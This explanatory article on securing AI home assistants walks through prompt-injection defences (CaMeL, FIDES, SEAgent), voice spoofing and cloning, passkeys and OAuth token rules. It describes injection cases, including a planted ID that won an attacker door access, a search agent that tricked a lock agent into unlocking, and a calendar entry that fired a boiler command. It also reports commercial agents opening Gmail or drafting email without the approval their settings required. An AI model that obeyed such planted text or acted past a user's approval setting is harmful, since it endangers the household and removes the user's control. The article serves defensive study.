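Say that camera footage has sensitivity 2 and the weather forecast 0. If the assistant writes a note about who came to the door and whether it was raining, the note has sensitivity 2, even though it contains no video. Daniel's number has clearance 2, so he can receive it. An unknown number has clearance 0, so the system blocks the message, no matter how persuasive the text that led the assistant to write it. The trust label limits what incoming information can cause the assistant to do. A stranger's message might have trust 0, and the household might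 require trust 1 for anything that opens a window, so the message could not get a window opened.

Applied strictly, this soon makes an assistant useless. Once the model reads a message from a stranger, anything it produces afterwards might depend on that message, so the system has to treat all of that output as untrusted. Two 2025 designs, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the problem by keeping outside text away from the model that does the planning.

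CaMeL divides the work between two language models and some ordinary software:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, which fixes the tools and their order.
2. Ordinary software runs the plan. When a step needs something from outside text, such as an arrival time in Martin's message, it passes the text to a quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the value. It has no tools, so instructions in the text can't make it act.
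4. The software labels the value with its origin and checks the rules before it makes the next tool call.

An instruction to turn on the boiler, hidden in the title of a calendar invitation, can't add a boiler command to this plan, because the privileged model finished the plan before anything opened the calendar.

FIDES lets the planning model proceed one step at a time:

1. The system labels whatever each tool returns for trust and confidentiality.
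2. It can store an untrusted result unread and give the planner only a reference to it, much like a sealed envelope with a number on it.
3. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, a separate model without tools answers a narrow question about them.
4. Before each tool call, the system compares the labels on the planner's material and on the arguments with a fixed policy.

The planner receives some results as it works, so it can change its later steps in ways that a plan fixed at the start does not allow.

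Both designs block some tasks that the user wants done. If Ruth says "Do what the plumber's email says about the boiler", the email has to influence the choice of action, which they prevent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, observes that separating privileges in this way makes it hard to stay flexible while a task is running. It also notes that CaMeL and FIDES build the policy into the system, so all users get the same one. PRUDENTIA, a later system that builds on FIDES, lets the user override its default rules so that a blocked task can go ahead, but it prompts the user about this on every query. At the time of the survey, nobody had extended CaMeL to handle policies for individual users.

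CaMeL also has a gap that matters in a home, because an attacker can change a tool's argument without changing the plan. Ji and colleagues set up a simulated house in which the owner says, "Grant access to my daughter, her ID is available in the recent message." CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the front door. But an attacker had added text to the message that gave the attacker's own ID as the guest's. The quarantined model passed that ID on, and the system ran the tools in the planned order but gave the attacker access.

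A rule that uses labels could catch this by refusing any ID that came from a message a guest can edit, but it would also refuse the daughter's real ID, which arrives the same way. A narrower tool that grants access only to people on a list the owner has drawn up would work better here, because a message could at worst select the wrong family friend.

### Rules based on what a tool does

Whereas CaMeL constrains the plan, SEAgent (Ji and colleagues, January 2026) leaves planning to the agents and controls the paths between tools. It uses *mandatory access control*, a central set of rules that binds every agent and that no agent can relax for itself.

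In SEAgent, each tool has five labels, which record what it acts on (local data, something external, or the physical world); whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output comes from a trusted source; and whether that output is personal. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes from one tool or agent to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule is that if unfiltered outside content has come in through any tool, no tool of moderate or high sensitivity may write or execute. Other rules stop an agent from emailing highly sensitive personal data, and stop untrusted documents or agents from triggering anything above low sensitivity.

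The graph is useful because taking a tool away from one agent doesn't stop it from using another agent's. Ji and colleagues installed a web-search agent containing hidden instructions in a system that also had a smart-lock agent. The search agent had no lock tool, so it broadcast a request to unlock the front door, and the lock agent complied. Engineers call this a *confused deputy* attack, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its powers for them. The calendar attack on Gemini worked similarly. SEAgent traced the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocked the last step.

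SEAgent also addresses injected instructions that take effect only when the user later says thank you. It clears the agents' context after each round of conversation. If a later round needs an earlier item, a memory module restores it along with its place in the graph, so a restored meeting title is still labelled untrusted.

None of the four rules that Ji and colleagues tested uses the "physical" label. Their front door is safe because they rated unlocking as highly sensitive. An owner who wants stricter protection could write a rule that no outside text may lead to any physical action. That would block an attack like the one on the boiler, but it would also block "Turn on the heating if my calendar says I'm home on Friday." SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, so if someone mislabelled a window tool as low in sensitivity, most of the rules would not stop the assistant from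 misusing it.

With correct labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8 per cent against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT. In InjecAgent, Ji and colleagues planted instructions for physically harmful actions in reference documents that the agent consults. These attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time with no defence and up to 55 per cent with IsolateGPT. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy attack only as a case study. Zhou warns that benchmarks for home assistants also run in virtual or simulated environments and can't replace trials in real homes.

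### Who gets to set the rules

All these systems need someone to decide what the assistant may do, and rules that suit a couple with a nine-year-old and a lodger's old keys still in circulation won't suit everyone. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that let individual users set the policy. They found 21, published between 2024 and 2026, and judged them by three aims: low effort for the user, formal rules with a precise meaning, and deterministic enforcement, which doesn't leave the decision to a language model.

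Twelve of the systems reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven use formal rules, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also have deterministic enforcement and two others have formal rules, but none fully combines all three. This is partly because the aims conflict. Ruth can say "Don't let strangers mess with the heating" in a few seconds, but a person or program then has to translate it into a condition that software can check. If a language model translates it, any mistakes it makes end up in the rules, though Ruth could at least read them before an attack.

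Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is achievable, and they name PRUDENTIA and AC4A as the closest. PRUDENTIA asks the user too often. AC4A seems further from this goal than they suggest because, by their own account, it lacks a concrete formal system and relies on outside tool providers for enforcement, which may itself use AI.

Only one of the 21 systems, GuardAgent, covers malicious users among several people who share an agent, which is roughly Ruth and Daniel's situation when a guest is staying. No project had formally verified that its enforcement code does what the rules require. That code is a small part of an agent, so verifying it would be more practical than verifying the rest.

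Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. None of the tests involved home devices. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely control. ChatGPT's agent mode operates a remote browser but offered no way to set permissions for it. It opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat required approval for the same action. The researchers also saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking when its permission was set to "Needs approval", and the underlying message was marked as not requiring approval.

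A draft is fairly harmless, but a setting that a model can interpret is a weaker limit than its label suggests, and a user would have no reason to suspect this. These closed products change often, so the particular faults may no longer exist.

### When limits get in the way

The main objection to these limits is that they sacrifice too much usefulness for too little safety. People want a language model in the house because it can handle requests nobody planned for, and every limit reduces that ability. The tools that remain can still do harm, as the example of the daughter's ID showed.

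The first half of the objection has some evidence behind it. Ji and colleagues measured how often agents made the correct tool calls in API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks with no attacks:

| Tools needed | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% |

IsolateGPT puts each tool in its own compartment, and it failed most tasks that needed tools to work together. SEAgent did about as well on tasks as a system with no defence, so the loss of function seems to depend heavily on the design. SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that an operator could prevent these by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But strangers can edit Wikipedia, so this would also open a route for attackers.

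The results were worse in a second version of the test, with SEAgent's memory module switched on. Correct calls fell from 73 to 68 per cent on average, which the researchers call modest, but from 74 to 50 per cent on tasks that needed two tools. The tests of attacks and of ordinary work also used different tasks. A low rate of false alarms in API-Bank doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the same rules would block in a house where the assistant reads messages all day and then adjusts the heating.

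A household doesn't have to apply the same limits everywhere. It can let the assistant dim a lamp in response to outside text, since a mistake there does no harm, and keep the strict rules for locks, windows, cameras and anything that sends data out. Most daily commands are probably harmless, in which case the household loses little convenience. The strict rules hinder only the few requests that combine outside information with a serious action, and Ruth can usually give the missing detail herself. She can say "Heat the guest room at six" instead of asking the assistant to find Martin's arrival time in his messages.

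Limits on a permitted tool cap the harm from misuse, though they don't prevent it. If a false message claims that Martin will arrive at two in the morning, the capped heater tool will still heat an empty guest room. But Daniel can work out in advance that the worst case is a night's heating at 23 degrees, or two hours' heating if he has limited the run. With the general tool, he couldn't list the possible outcomes.

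This works for a heater because a moderate setting does moderate harm, but a door has no moderate setting. Daniel can restrict the hours or the number of times the assistant may unlock it, but a burglar needs only one unlocking within those limits. If the household wants the assistant to open the door, the decision has to depend on more than the command, starting with who is asking.

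## How can the system know which person is giving a command?

When someone asks the assistant to unlock Ruth and Daniel's front door, the system needs to know who is asking and whether that person may open it. Many products check something easier, such as whose account the speaker uses, and treat the result as an answer to both questions. Four facts need separating:

| Fact | Usual evidence | How it can be true when Ruth asked for nothing |
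|---|---|---|
| An account is signed in | Ruth set up the kitchen unit with her account | Martin talks to the unit |
| A known voice spoke | The sound resembles Ruth's enrolled voice | Someone plays a recording of Ruth |
| A resident is present | Ruth's phone is on the home Wi-Fi | Ruth is asleep upstairs while a passer-by shouts through the letterbox |
| This resident may take this action | The household's rules let Ruth unlock the door | The rules are right, but the speaker is somebody else |

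Until a household sets up voice recognition, the system treats every command as coming from the signed-in account holder. Google warns that anyone in the home can then ask about information the owner has made available to the company's speakers.

Products can also rely on one good check for too long. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* describes a setting, not offered with the newer Alexa+, that withholds personal answers while the user's phone is locked. On Alexa smart glasses, unlocking the phone once allows every kind of answer for two hours. Although the unlock is good evidence of who held the phone at the time, it is poor evidence of who is wearing the glasses 90 minutes later.

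Identifying the speaker perfectly still wouldn't stop instructions planted in text the assistant reads. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the victim herself thanked the assistant, so a voice check on her thanks would have let the boiler command through.

### How a voice becomes a score

*Speaker verification* checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, whatever the words are.

1. At enrolment, Ruth says a few phrases. A neural network converts the sound into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The network has learned from many speakers to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person.
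2. When someone gives a command, the network converts that sound into a second list.
3. The software calculates how similar the two lists are.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software accepts the speaker as Ruth.

A common measure for step 3 is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For lists u and v,

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For example, if each voice were represented by two numbers instead of hundreds, Ruth's enrolled voice might be (3, 4). A command that gives (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and one that gives (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept (4, 3) and reject (5, 0).

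The system can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* lets someone else pass as Ruth, and a *false rejection* turns Ruth away. The rates are

false acceptance rate = other people's accepted attempts / all other people's attempts

false rejection rate = Ruth's rejected attempts / all Ruth's attempts

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so neither rate means much without the other. Researchers often report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

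A stranger's repeated attempts aren't independent either, because the stranger has the same voice each time. If they were independent and the false acceptance rate were 1 per cent, the earlier formula for repeated attacks would give a stranger who tries 50 times about a 39.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of succeeding at least once. At one extreme of dependence, one stranger in a hundred sounds enough like Ruth to pass every time and the other 99 never pass. Ruth's sister, for example, might always pass. The false acceptance rate is still 1 per cent, but no stranger gains anything from trying again. An attacker who changes pitch or accent after each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

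Limiting attempts would help, since a stranger with an independent 1 per cent chance of being accepted on each try has only a 4.9 per cent chance of being accepted within five tries. But a kitchen unit picks up visitors and television all day, so the system would struggle to tell failed attempts from ordinary noise. Enrolling more people also raises the risk of a false match. If six residents have enrolled and a stranger has an independent 1 per cent chance of matching each of them, the chance of matching at least one is about 5.9 per cent.

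### Sound with nobody behind it

A microphone can register a command when nobody has spoken near it. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), researchers at Zhejiang University shifted spoken commands to frequencies too high for people to hear, and imperfections in the microphone's circuits turned part of the signal back into ordinary speech. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara and colleagues pointed a laser at the microphone and varied the laser's brightness, which had the same effect as sound. This worked from up to 110 metres away and through a window. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito and colleagues made an Echo speaker play commands that it then obeyed.

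These experiments tested devices available at the time, so they can't show how many speakers on sale in 2026 have the same weaknesses. They do show why recognizing a person's voice doesn't establish that the person is present. If an attacker uses a laser to send a recording of Ruth's voice from across the street, the voice-match score can be high even though the kitchen is empty.

### Recorded and cloned voices

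False acceptance rates normally measure how often a system accepts strangers who speak in their own voices. A recording contains Ruth's real voice, so raising the threshold does little against it. Asking the speaker to repeat random words was once a reasonable defence, because an attacker was unlikely to have a recording of Ruth saying them.

Voice cloning weakens the check that asks a speaker for random words. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes two cloning methods. Text-to-speech turns typed words into speech in the target's voice, while voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the target. An attacker who has prepared a clone could use either to answer the request. According to the same study, ready-made services and free models have removed the need for expertise.

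Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned voices pass verification. They took 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and trained three free cloning systems on it. They set the verifier's threshold so that only one in 10,000 attempts by ordinary impostors would pass.

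| Cloning system | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Raising it to about 0.68 would still let through roughly half of the Bert-VITS2 clones. It would also reject some of the speakers' own commands, because two genuine recordings of the same person usually score between 0.6 and 0.8.

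Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that clones bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but they tested a verifier they had trained themselves. They don't report how often it rejected the real speakers. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that the study did little testing of the distortion that physical equipment adds. A clone played through a loudspeaker outside Ruth's window might fool a verifier less often than a clean audio file would. The results are strong evidence that a low false acceptance rate doesn't protect against clones, but weak evidence of how often a clone would fool Alexa or Gemini in a home.

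They also don't show that a few seconds of speech are enough for an attacker. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) notes that the makers of many recent systems claim this. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), researchers cloned voices from as little as one sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on a verification model. But scores from different models aren't comparable, and the researchers used theirs to check the quality of the clones, not to try to break into anything. The amount of speech needed hardly matters if the attacker knows Ruth, since someone like Martin could record 20 minutes of her speech over dinner.

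A second program can look for signs that speech is synthetic. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on cloned speech from the three systems it was trained on. On speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate rose to 24.84 per cent. That test used only 326 clips, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. At that error rate, if Ruth and Daniel gave twenty genuine commands a day, the detector would wrongly flag about five of them as synthetic and miss about a quarter of the fakes.

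Kitchens are also noisy. When speech was only ten times as powerful as the background noise, the error rate on familiar clones rose from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. Training on noisy examples reduced it to 2.55 per cent, so noise looks easier to manage than unfamiliar cloning systems.

Playing fake speech through a loudspeaker can also make it harder to detect. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played synthetic speech aloud and re-recorded it with many combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent. An attacker outside a house has to play the cloned voice aloud anyway, which may make it a worse match for Ruth's voice but may also help it get past the detector.

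### What Google, Amazon and Apple document

Google, Amazon and Apple present voice recognition mainly as a way to personalise answers, and their instructions for it include no error rates. Google says its version, Voice Match, is for telling users apart, hands-free use and better recognition in noisy places. It warns that a smart speaker may mistake a recording or another person's voice for the owner's and give out the owner's information. Google also says, on an older page for Google Assistant, that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email.

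Voice Match nevertheless controls access to some sensitive material. Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* says the assistant withholds results from Gmail, the calendar and photos if it doesn't recognise the voice. But if an owner turns Voice Match off and then turns personal results back on, anyone can get them. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says household managers can limit spoken searches of camera history to people whose voices match, or open them to guests and children. Even if searches of the hall camera's history are limited this way, a recording of a matching voice might pass the check, and the resulting disclosure can't be reversed.

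Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* does not mention these weaknesses. It describes Voice ID as a way to get personal messages, calendars and music, and to let only recognised household members place orders. Alexa+ also includes Voice ID, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. A false acceptance could therefore cost the household money, although an unwanted order is easier to reverse than a burglary.

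Apple goes further in linking voice to physical devices. *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* lists control of "secure accessories" among the features that voice recognition enables. A HomePod may ask the user to authenticate on an iPhone for some requests, but Apple doesn't list which ones. A MacRumors forum user, StumpyBloke, reported that any HomePod would unlock his front door while his phone was locked, and another user replied that his HomePod had told him to continue on his phone. Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish what Siri does, so an owner should test it before relying on either behaviour.

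If Siri calls someone by the wrong name, that person can correct it by saying "No, this is" and their own name. This is harmless when Siri is choosing music. If the correction also gave access to the named person's messages, voice recognition wouldn't protect them, because anyone could claim that name. Apple's instructions leave it unclear whether it does. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, the owner's phone gets a notification when Siri fulfils a personal request, so the owner might learn of a message they didn't send.

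For doors, most systems rely on the PIN step described earlier, according to the lock maker Schlage. Nuki, another lock maker, said in 2026 that voice locking and unlocking through Google Home had stopped working with the switch to Gemini, and blamed the PIN requirement. This suggests that Google does not consider a recognised voice sufficient, since it could otherwise have dropped the PIN for enrolled residents.

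### Phones, passkeys and distance

A phone can provide better evidence than a voice, but how much better depends on what the system asks it to do.

| Check | What a pass shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked phone | Someone unlocked this phone at some point | Ella borrows it for a game |
| Passkey with a fingerprint or face check | Someone has just passed the check on a device that holds Ruth's key | Another person knows the phone's code, or forces Ruth to use her finger |
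| Proximity | The phone is near | Ruth isn't with it, or an attacker relays its signal |

Google's one-tap unlock shows why an unlocked phone is weak evidence of who is giving a command. Google explains that its Home app can save a lock's passcode on a particular phone so that the owner needn't type it each time. If Ruth saves the passcode on her phone, Ella can also open the lock without typing it when she has that phone.

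With a *passkey*, the home system requires proof at the moment of the command. The passkey consists of two mathematically linked keys. Ruth's phone stores the private key, and the home system has the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.

1. Someone asks the assistant to unlock the front door.
2. The home system creates a random number, called a *challenge*, and sends it to Ruth's phone.
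3. The phone asks for her fingerprint or face.
4. If that check succeeds, the phone uses the private key to sign data that includes the challenge and identifies the service.
5. The system uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the phone reports a successful user check.

An attacker can't reuse a recording of yesterday's exchange because today's challenge is different. Cloning Ruth's voice doesn't help, since the private key isn't derived from her voice. A fake website can't collect a usable signature either, because the signed data would identify the wrong service.

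The phone only confirms to the home system that it accepted someone, and never sends Ruth's fingerprint. Phones usually accept a numerical code when the fingerprint or face check fails, so Daniel can produce Ruth's signature if he knows her code. Some passkeys also sync between devices through an online account, so an attacker who takes over that account may be able to use the key on another device. A signature also doesn't show that Ruth spoke the command or read what she was approving.

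Nor does a passkey show where she is. For that, the system can check whether her phone is near the door, often by the strength of its Bluetooth signal. An attacker can defeat this with two radios, one near the phone and one near the door, that pass the signal along. Ultra-wideband radio, which some newer phones have, measures distance by time instead. The lock sends a pulse, the phone replies after a known delay, and

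d = c × (t_total − t_reply) / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. If the phone is really 30 metres away, the pulses need 200 nanoseconds for the round trip, and an ordinary relay can only add to that. The timing isn't perfectly safe. Leu and colleagues, in *Ghost Peak* (2022), sometimes made a distant device appear close by disturbing the pulses.

A burglar might pass both a voice check and a phone proximity check by playing Ruth's voice through the letterbox while she sleeps with her phone beside the bed. The system correctly detects her voice and her phone, but they are in different places. The passkey avoids this because the person who passes the check has to be at the phone.

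### The child, the guest and the second adult

Google Home gives each household member one of two roles, Admin or Member. By default, a child under 13 is a Member without permission to see the household's history or change its settings. But Android Authority reports that these children can control lights, play music and unlock doors. Ruth wants Ella to be able to dim the lights but not unlock the door, so the default role is too broad. The household could choose a lock that requires a passcode for remote unlocking, keep the code from Ella, and turn off one-tap unlock on any phone she borrows.

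A child's voice is a poor basis for restricting what she can do. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* suggests that homes with more than six members enrol children and guests first, because they may need specific controls. But if the system restricts a child only when it recognises her, she gains powers whenever it fails to. Her voice will change as she grows, and she could disguise it. An unrecognised speaker should therefore have no more powers than the most restricted person in the house. Gemini for Home partly follows this rule by filtering answers to guests unless the household turns the filter off.

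Parents may also have had a practical reason not to give a child an account. According to Google, in late May 2026 a home with a supervised child account couldn't join early access to Gemini for Home. Without an account, Ella would have been treated like any other unrecognised speaker.

Martin needs to get in for two weeks, but not by voice. Daniel can use Google Home to give him a passcode for the lock with start and end dates. If Daniel forgets to set the dates, the code keeps working. Daniel can let Martin use the lights, the music and the limited heater tool from the kitchen unit without identifying himself. Google's Guest Mode hides the owner's personal results, but anyone can turn it off by voice, so Daniel shouldn't count on it to keep Martin out of the calendar.

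Daniel should have his own account and passkey instead of sharing Ruth's. Otherwise the log won't show which of them gave a command, and nobody can change his permissions without changing hers. For the front door, the system could send the challenge to whichever adult made the request. If Ruth has flour on her hands, she may find it quicker to open the door herself than to answer the challenge.

Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people for *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (2018) and found that the access people wanted to give depended on who would receive it and which function it covered, even within one device. Two roles are too few to set permissions this specific. A household might trust a babysitter to answer the door and see who is outside, but not to delete recordings or add another person's code.

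### When the right person is the danger

Authentication offers little protection from an abusive partner who has a valid login, because a passkey would correctly confirm that person's identity. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed and colleagues, 2018) studied technology and partner violence with 89 participants, including survivors and professionals who support them. Many of the attacks needed no technical skill because abusers used ordinary apps and accounts in ways the designers had allowed.

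The division of roles matters more here. Google says a Google Home Admin can view camera recordings and presence history, change every setting and remove other people from the home. If a couple has one Admin, the other partner can't remove that person or limit what they see. If both are Admins, either can remove the other, so whoever acts first after an argument keeps control. A product could require both adults to agree before either loses access, but an abuser could then block the removal that would protect the victim.

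Records of who did what can expose misuse, but they can also be used for surveillance. When a Google speaker doesn't recognise a voice, it may save the text of the request in the owner's account. If someone asks the speaker about a women's shelter, a partner who owns the account could read the request. A log of door commands would let both partners see who unlocked the house and when, and it needn't include other requests to the assistant.

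### People whom a check shuts out

Voice control is sometimes the only practical way for a disabled person to open a door or turn on a heater, but speaker verification may work badly for that person if Parkinson's disease or a stroke has changed their speech. Average error rates can hide this. If four residents give equal numbers of commands, and the system falsely rejects three of them 2 per cent of the time and the fourth 40 per cent of the time, the average false rejection rate is 11.5 per cent.

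Lowering the threshold for the fourth resident would reduce the rejections, but it would make that person easier to impersonate. This may be acceptable for lamps and a heater with tight limits, where the household might not need a voice check at all. For the door, a different kind of proof is better. Someone who can't hold a phone might wear a small key with a large button, or use a device on a wheelchair that answers the system's challenge. Anyone who has such a key could use it, so the household has to be able to cancel it if it goes missing. A resident who has trouble with fingerprints might use a passkey with a face check or a code.

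The household should set up an alternative to the voice check in advance and give it the same limits. If anyone who fails the voice check can answer an easy question instead, an attacker will fail the voice check on purpose.

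## How does a device know that a command is authorised, meant for it and not a repeat?

Suppose Ruth has asked for the front door to be opened and passed the fingerprint check on her phone. The home system has good evidence that she wants the door open, but the lock can check only the message it receives and its own records.

Giving the assistant Ruth's password for the lock maker's account would be the quickest way to let it send that message. But the assistant could then do everything she can, such as adding door codes or changing the password, and the log would record its actions as hers. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people often hand over their passwords like this. NIST argues that each agent should have its own credentials, tied to the person it works for.

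### Lending powers without sharing a password

OAuth is the usual standard for lending a program limited access to an account. If Ruth connects the assistant to her lock this way, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant's app opens the lock maker's login page in Ruth's browser and lists the powers it wants, which OAuth calls *scopes*. It also makes up a secret and sends a scrambled version of it.
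2. Ruth logs in on that page and agrees. The app never receives her password.
3. The lock maker's authorisation server, the computer that issues tokens, sends the app a short-lived code.
4. The app sends back the code with the unscrambled secret, which shows that it is the same app that started the exchange. The server gives it an access token.
5. The app attaches the token to each request. The lock maker's service checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired, and that its scopes cover the request.

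Ruth can now end the assistant's access without changing her password. But using a login page doesn't guarantee that the access she grants is narrow, as Home Assistant's default settings for chat apps show. Scopes are only as narrow as the lock maker has made them, so if the only one available is "control my locks", Ruth can't let the assistant lock her door without also letting it unlock it. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets an app ask for more specific permissions than a fixed scope allows.

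### Recording who acts for whom

If the token names only Ruth, the lock maker's service can't tell whether she or the assistant sent a command. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes a *token exchange* that fixes this. The hub sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for Ruth and one for the assistant, and gets back a new token with Ruth as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, where the new token names Ruth but not the assistant.

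With both names in the token, the service can apply a simple rule:

allowed actions = Ruth's powers ∩ the assistant's powers ∩ the token's scopes

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Suppose Ruth may unlock the door and add codes, the assistant may unlock the door and set the heater, and the token covers only unlocking. Then the assistant can unlock the door for Ruth, but it can't add a code. RFC 8693 supplies the names but leaves this rule to the service. If the service ignores the actor, here the assistant, the only benefit is a better log.

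The names also help less when one agent hands work to another. A token can list earlier actors, but under the standard, services are to base decisions only on the subject and the current actor. In the attack described earlier, where a web-search agent got a smart-lock agent to open the door, the current actor would be the lock agent, which is allowed to open it.

Support for token exchange in home assistants is patchy. In May 2026, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) noted that a request to add it explicitly to the Model Context Protocol was still open and that businesses were improvising. Cloud companies already sell something similar. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a token that carries the user's details to later services, so they can apply that user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials. The AWS service is designed for companies building agents rather than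 for households.

### The confused deputy

The second name in the token matters because a confused deputy uses its own powers for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write in a system folder. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of a file in that folder, and it overwrote the billing records stored there. The user had no right to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

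Ella could do much the same by asking the assistant to open the door. If the hub sends the command with its own full permissions, the lock maker's service accepts it because the hub may unlock doors. If the token names Ella as the subject, the service refuses because she may not. This works only if the hub identifies her correctly. If it mistakes her voice for Ruth's, it will request a token that names Ruth.

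Tokens create another version of the problem. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes a customer who searches the web for a tool server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that seems legitimate. Suppose Daniel connects his chat app to a criminal's travel server in this way. The server directs the app to the authorisation server that issues tokens for Daniel's home. Daniel sees a login page he recognises and approves the request. The app sends the new token to the travel server, which presents it to the home's tool server and opens the garage.

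RFC 8707, also from 2020, prevents this by restricting the token's *audience*. When the app asks for a token, it states the address of the server it will use the token with. The authorisation server writes that address into the token, and the home's tool server refuses a token issued for a travel site. The current Model Context Protocol rules (2026), dated 28 July, require apps to state the address and tool servers to check that each token was meant for them. Tool servers also may not pass the app's token to another service, so a home server that needs the lock maker's cloud has to get a separate token for it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as a response to failures of this kind.

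The rules have gaps. They state that the benefit depends on the authorisation server supporting the feature, and neither Ruth nor Daniel could easily find out whether theirs does. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), made authorisation optional and said that developers should not apply these rules to tool servers that run on the same computer as the app and exchange text with it directly. An audience check can't stop the travel server from replying with injected text. If that text leads the assistant to open the garage, the assistant will call the home server with the correct token.

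### The right lock and the right Alex

An audience restriction names an address, but the app still has to check that it has reached the genuine server at that address. On the web, it does this using a *certificate*, a signed statement that links a public key to a name such as a web address. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, which an impostor can't do.

A device that skips this check can accept commands from the wrong server. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Nuki smart locks*, published by the security firm NCC Group in July 2022, reports that Nuki's lock and its bridge, which connects the lock to the internet, did not check certificates. The traffic was encrypted, but someone positioned between the lock and Nuki's servers could pose as each to the other and read or change their messages.

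Even a correct check proves only that the server controls its name. The criminal's travel site can have a valid certificate for its own address. Locks have a similar problem, because "front door" is a label that Daniel typed in when he installed them. If he mixed up the front and back locks, both will pass the identity check, but the assistant will open the wrong door. He can rule this out by operating each lock once after setup and seeing which bolt moves.

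People's names are harder to match to the right account. Suppose Daniel tells the assistant, "Send Alex the door code." He means Alex Reid, who is coming to fix the boiler, but the assistant picks Alex Moore, a former colleague who is also in his contacts. The messaging service confirms that the encryption key belongs to Alex Moore's account, and encryption prevents anyone else from reading the message. Both protections work, but the code still goes to the wrong person. A certificate links a key to an account, but it doesn't show which Alex Daniel meant.

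Software outside the model can catch this mistake by looking up the name in Daniel's contacts and continuing only if there is exactly one match. If there are two, it asks him which one he means, showing their surnames. Later steps should use the chosen contact's account number, because a model working from only the name "Alex" might pick the other one. The lookup also shouldn't use names attached to incoming messages, since any stranger can call himself Alex. A single match can still be the wrong person. If Daniel hasn't saved the repairman's number yet, the only Alex in his contacts is the former colleague.

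### One unlock command, field by field

Once the system has determined the sender and the target, it can include both in the command. The example below is a simplified design, not the format of a particular product. The hub signs the whole command with its private key, and the lock has the matching public key.

| Field | Value | What the lock checks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ruth | Ruth may unlock this door |
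| Assistant | The kitchen assistant | The household lets it unlock this door for her |
| Target | Lock 7F2C | This is the lock's own number |
| Action | Unlock | The permission covers unlocking |
| Challenge | A random number the lock sent five seconds ago | It is the number the lock sent, and no earlier command has used it |
| Counter | 4,182 | It is higher than the last accepted number, 4,181 |
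| Expiry | 7.02 pm and 15 seconds | The lock's clock hasn't passed this time |
| Signature | Calculated from all the other fields | It fits the hub's public key and every field above |

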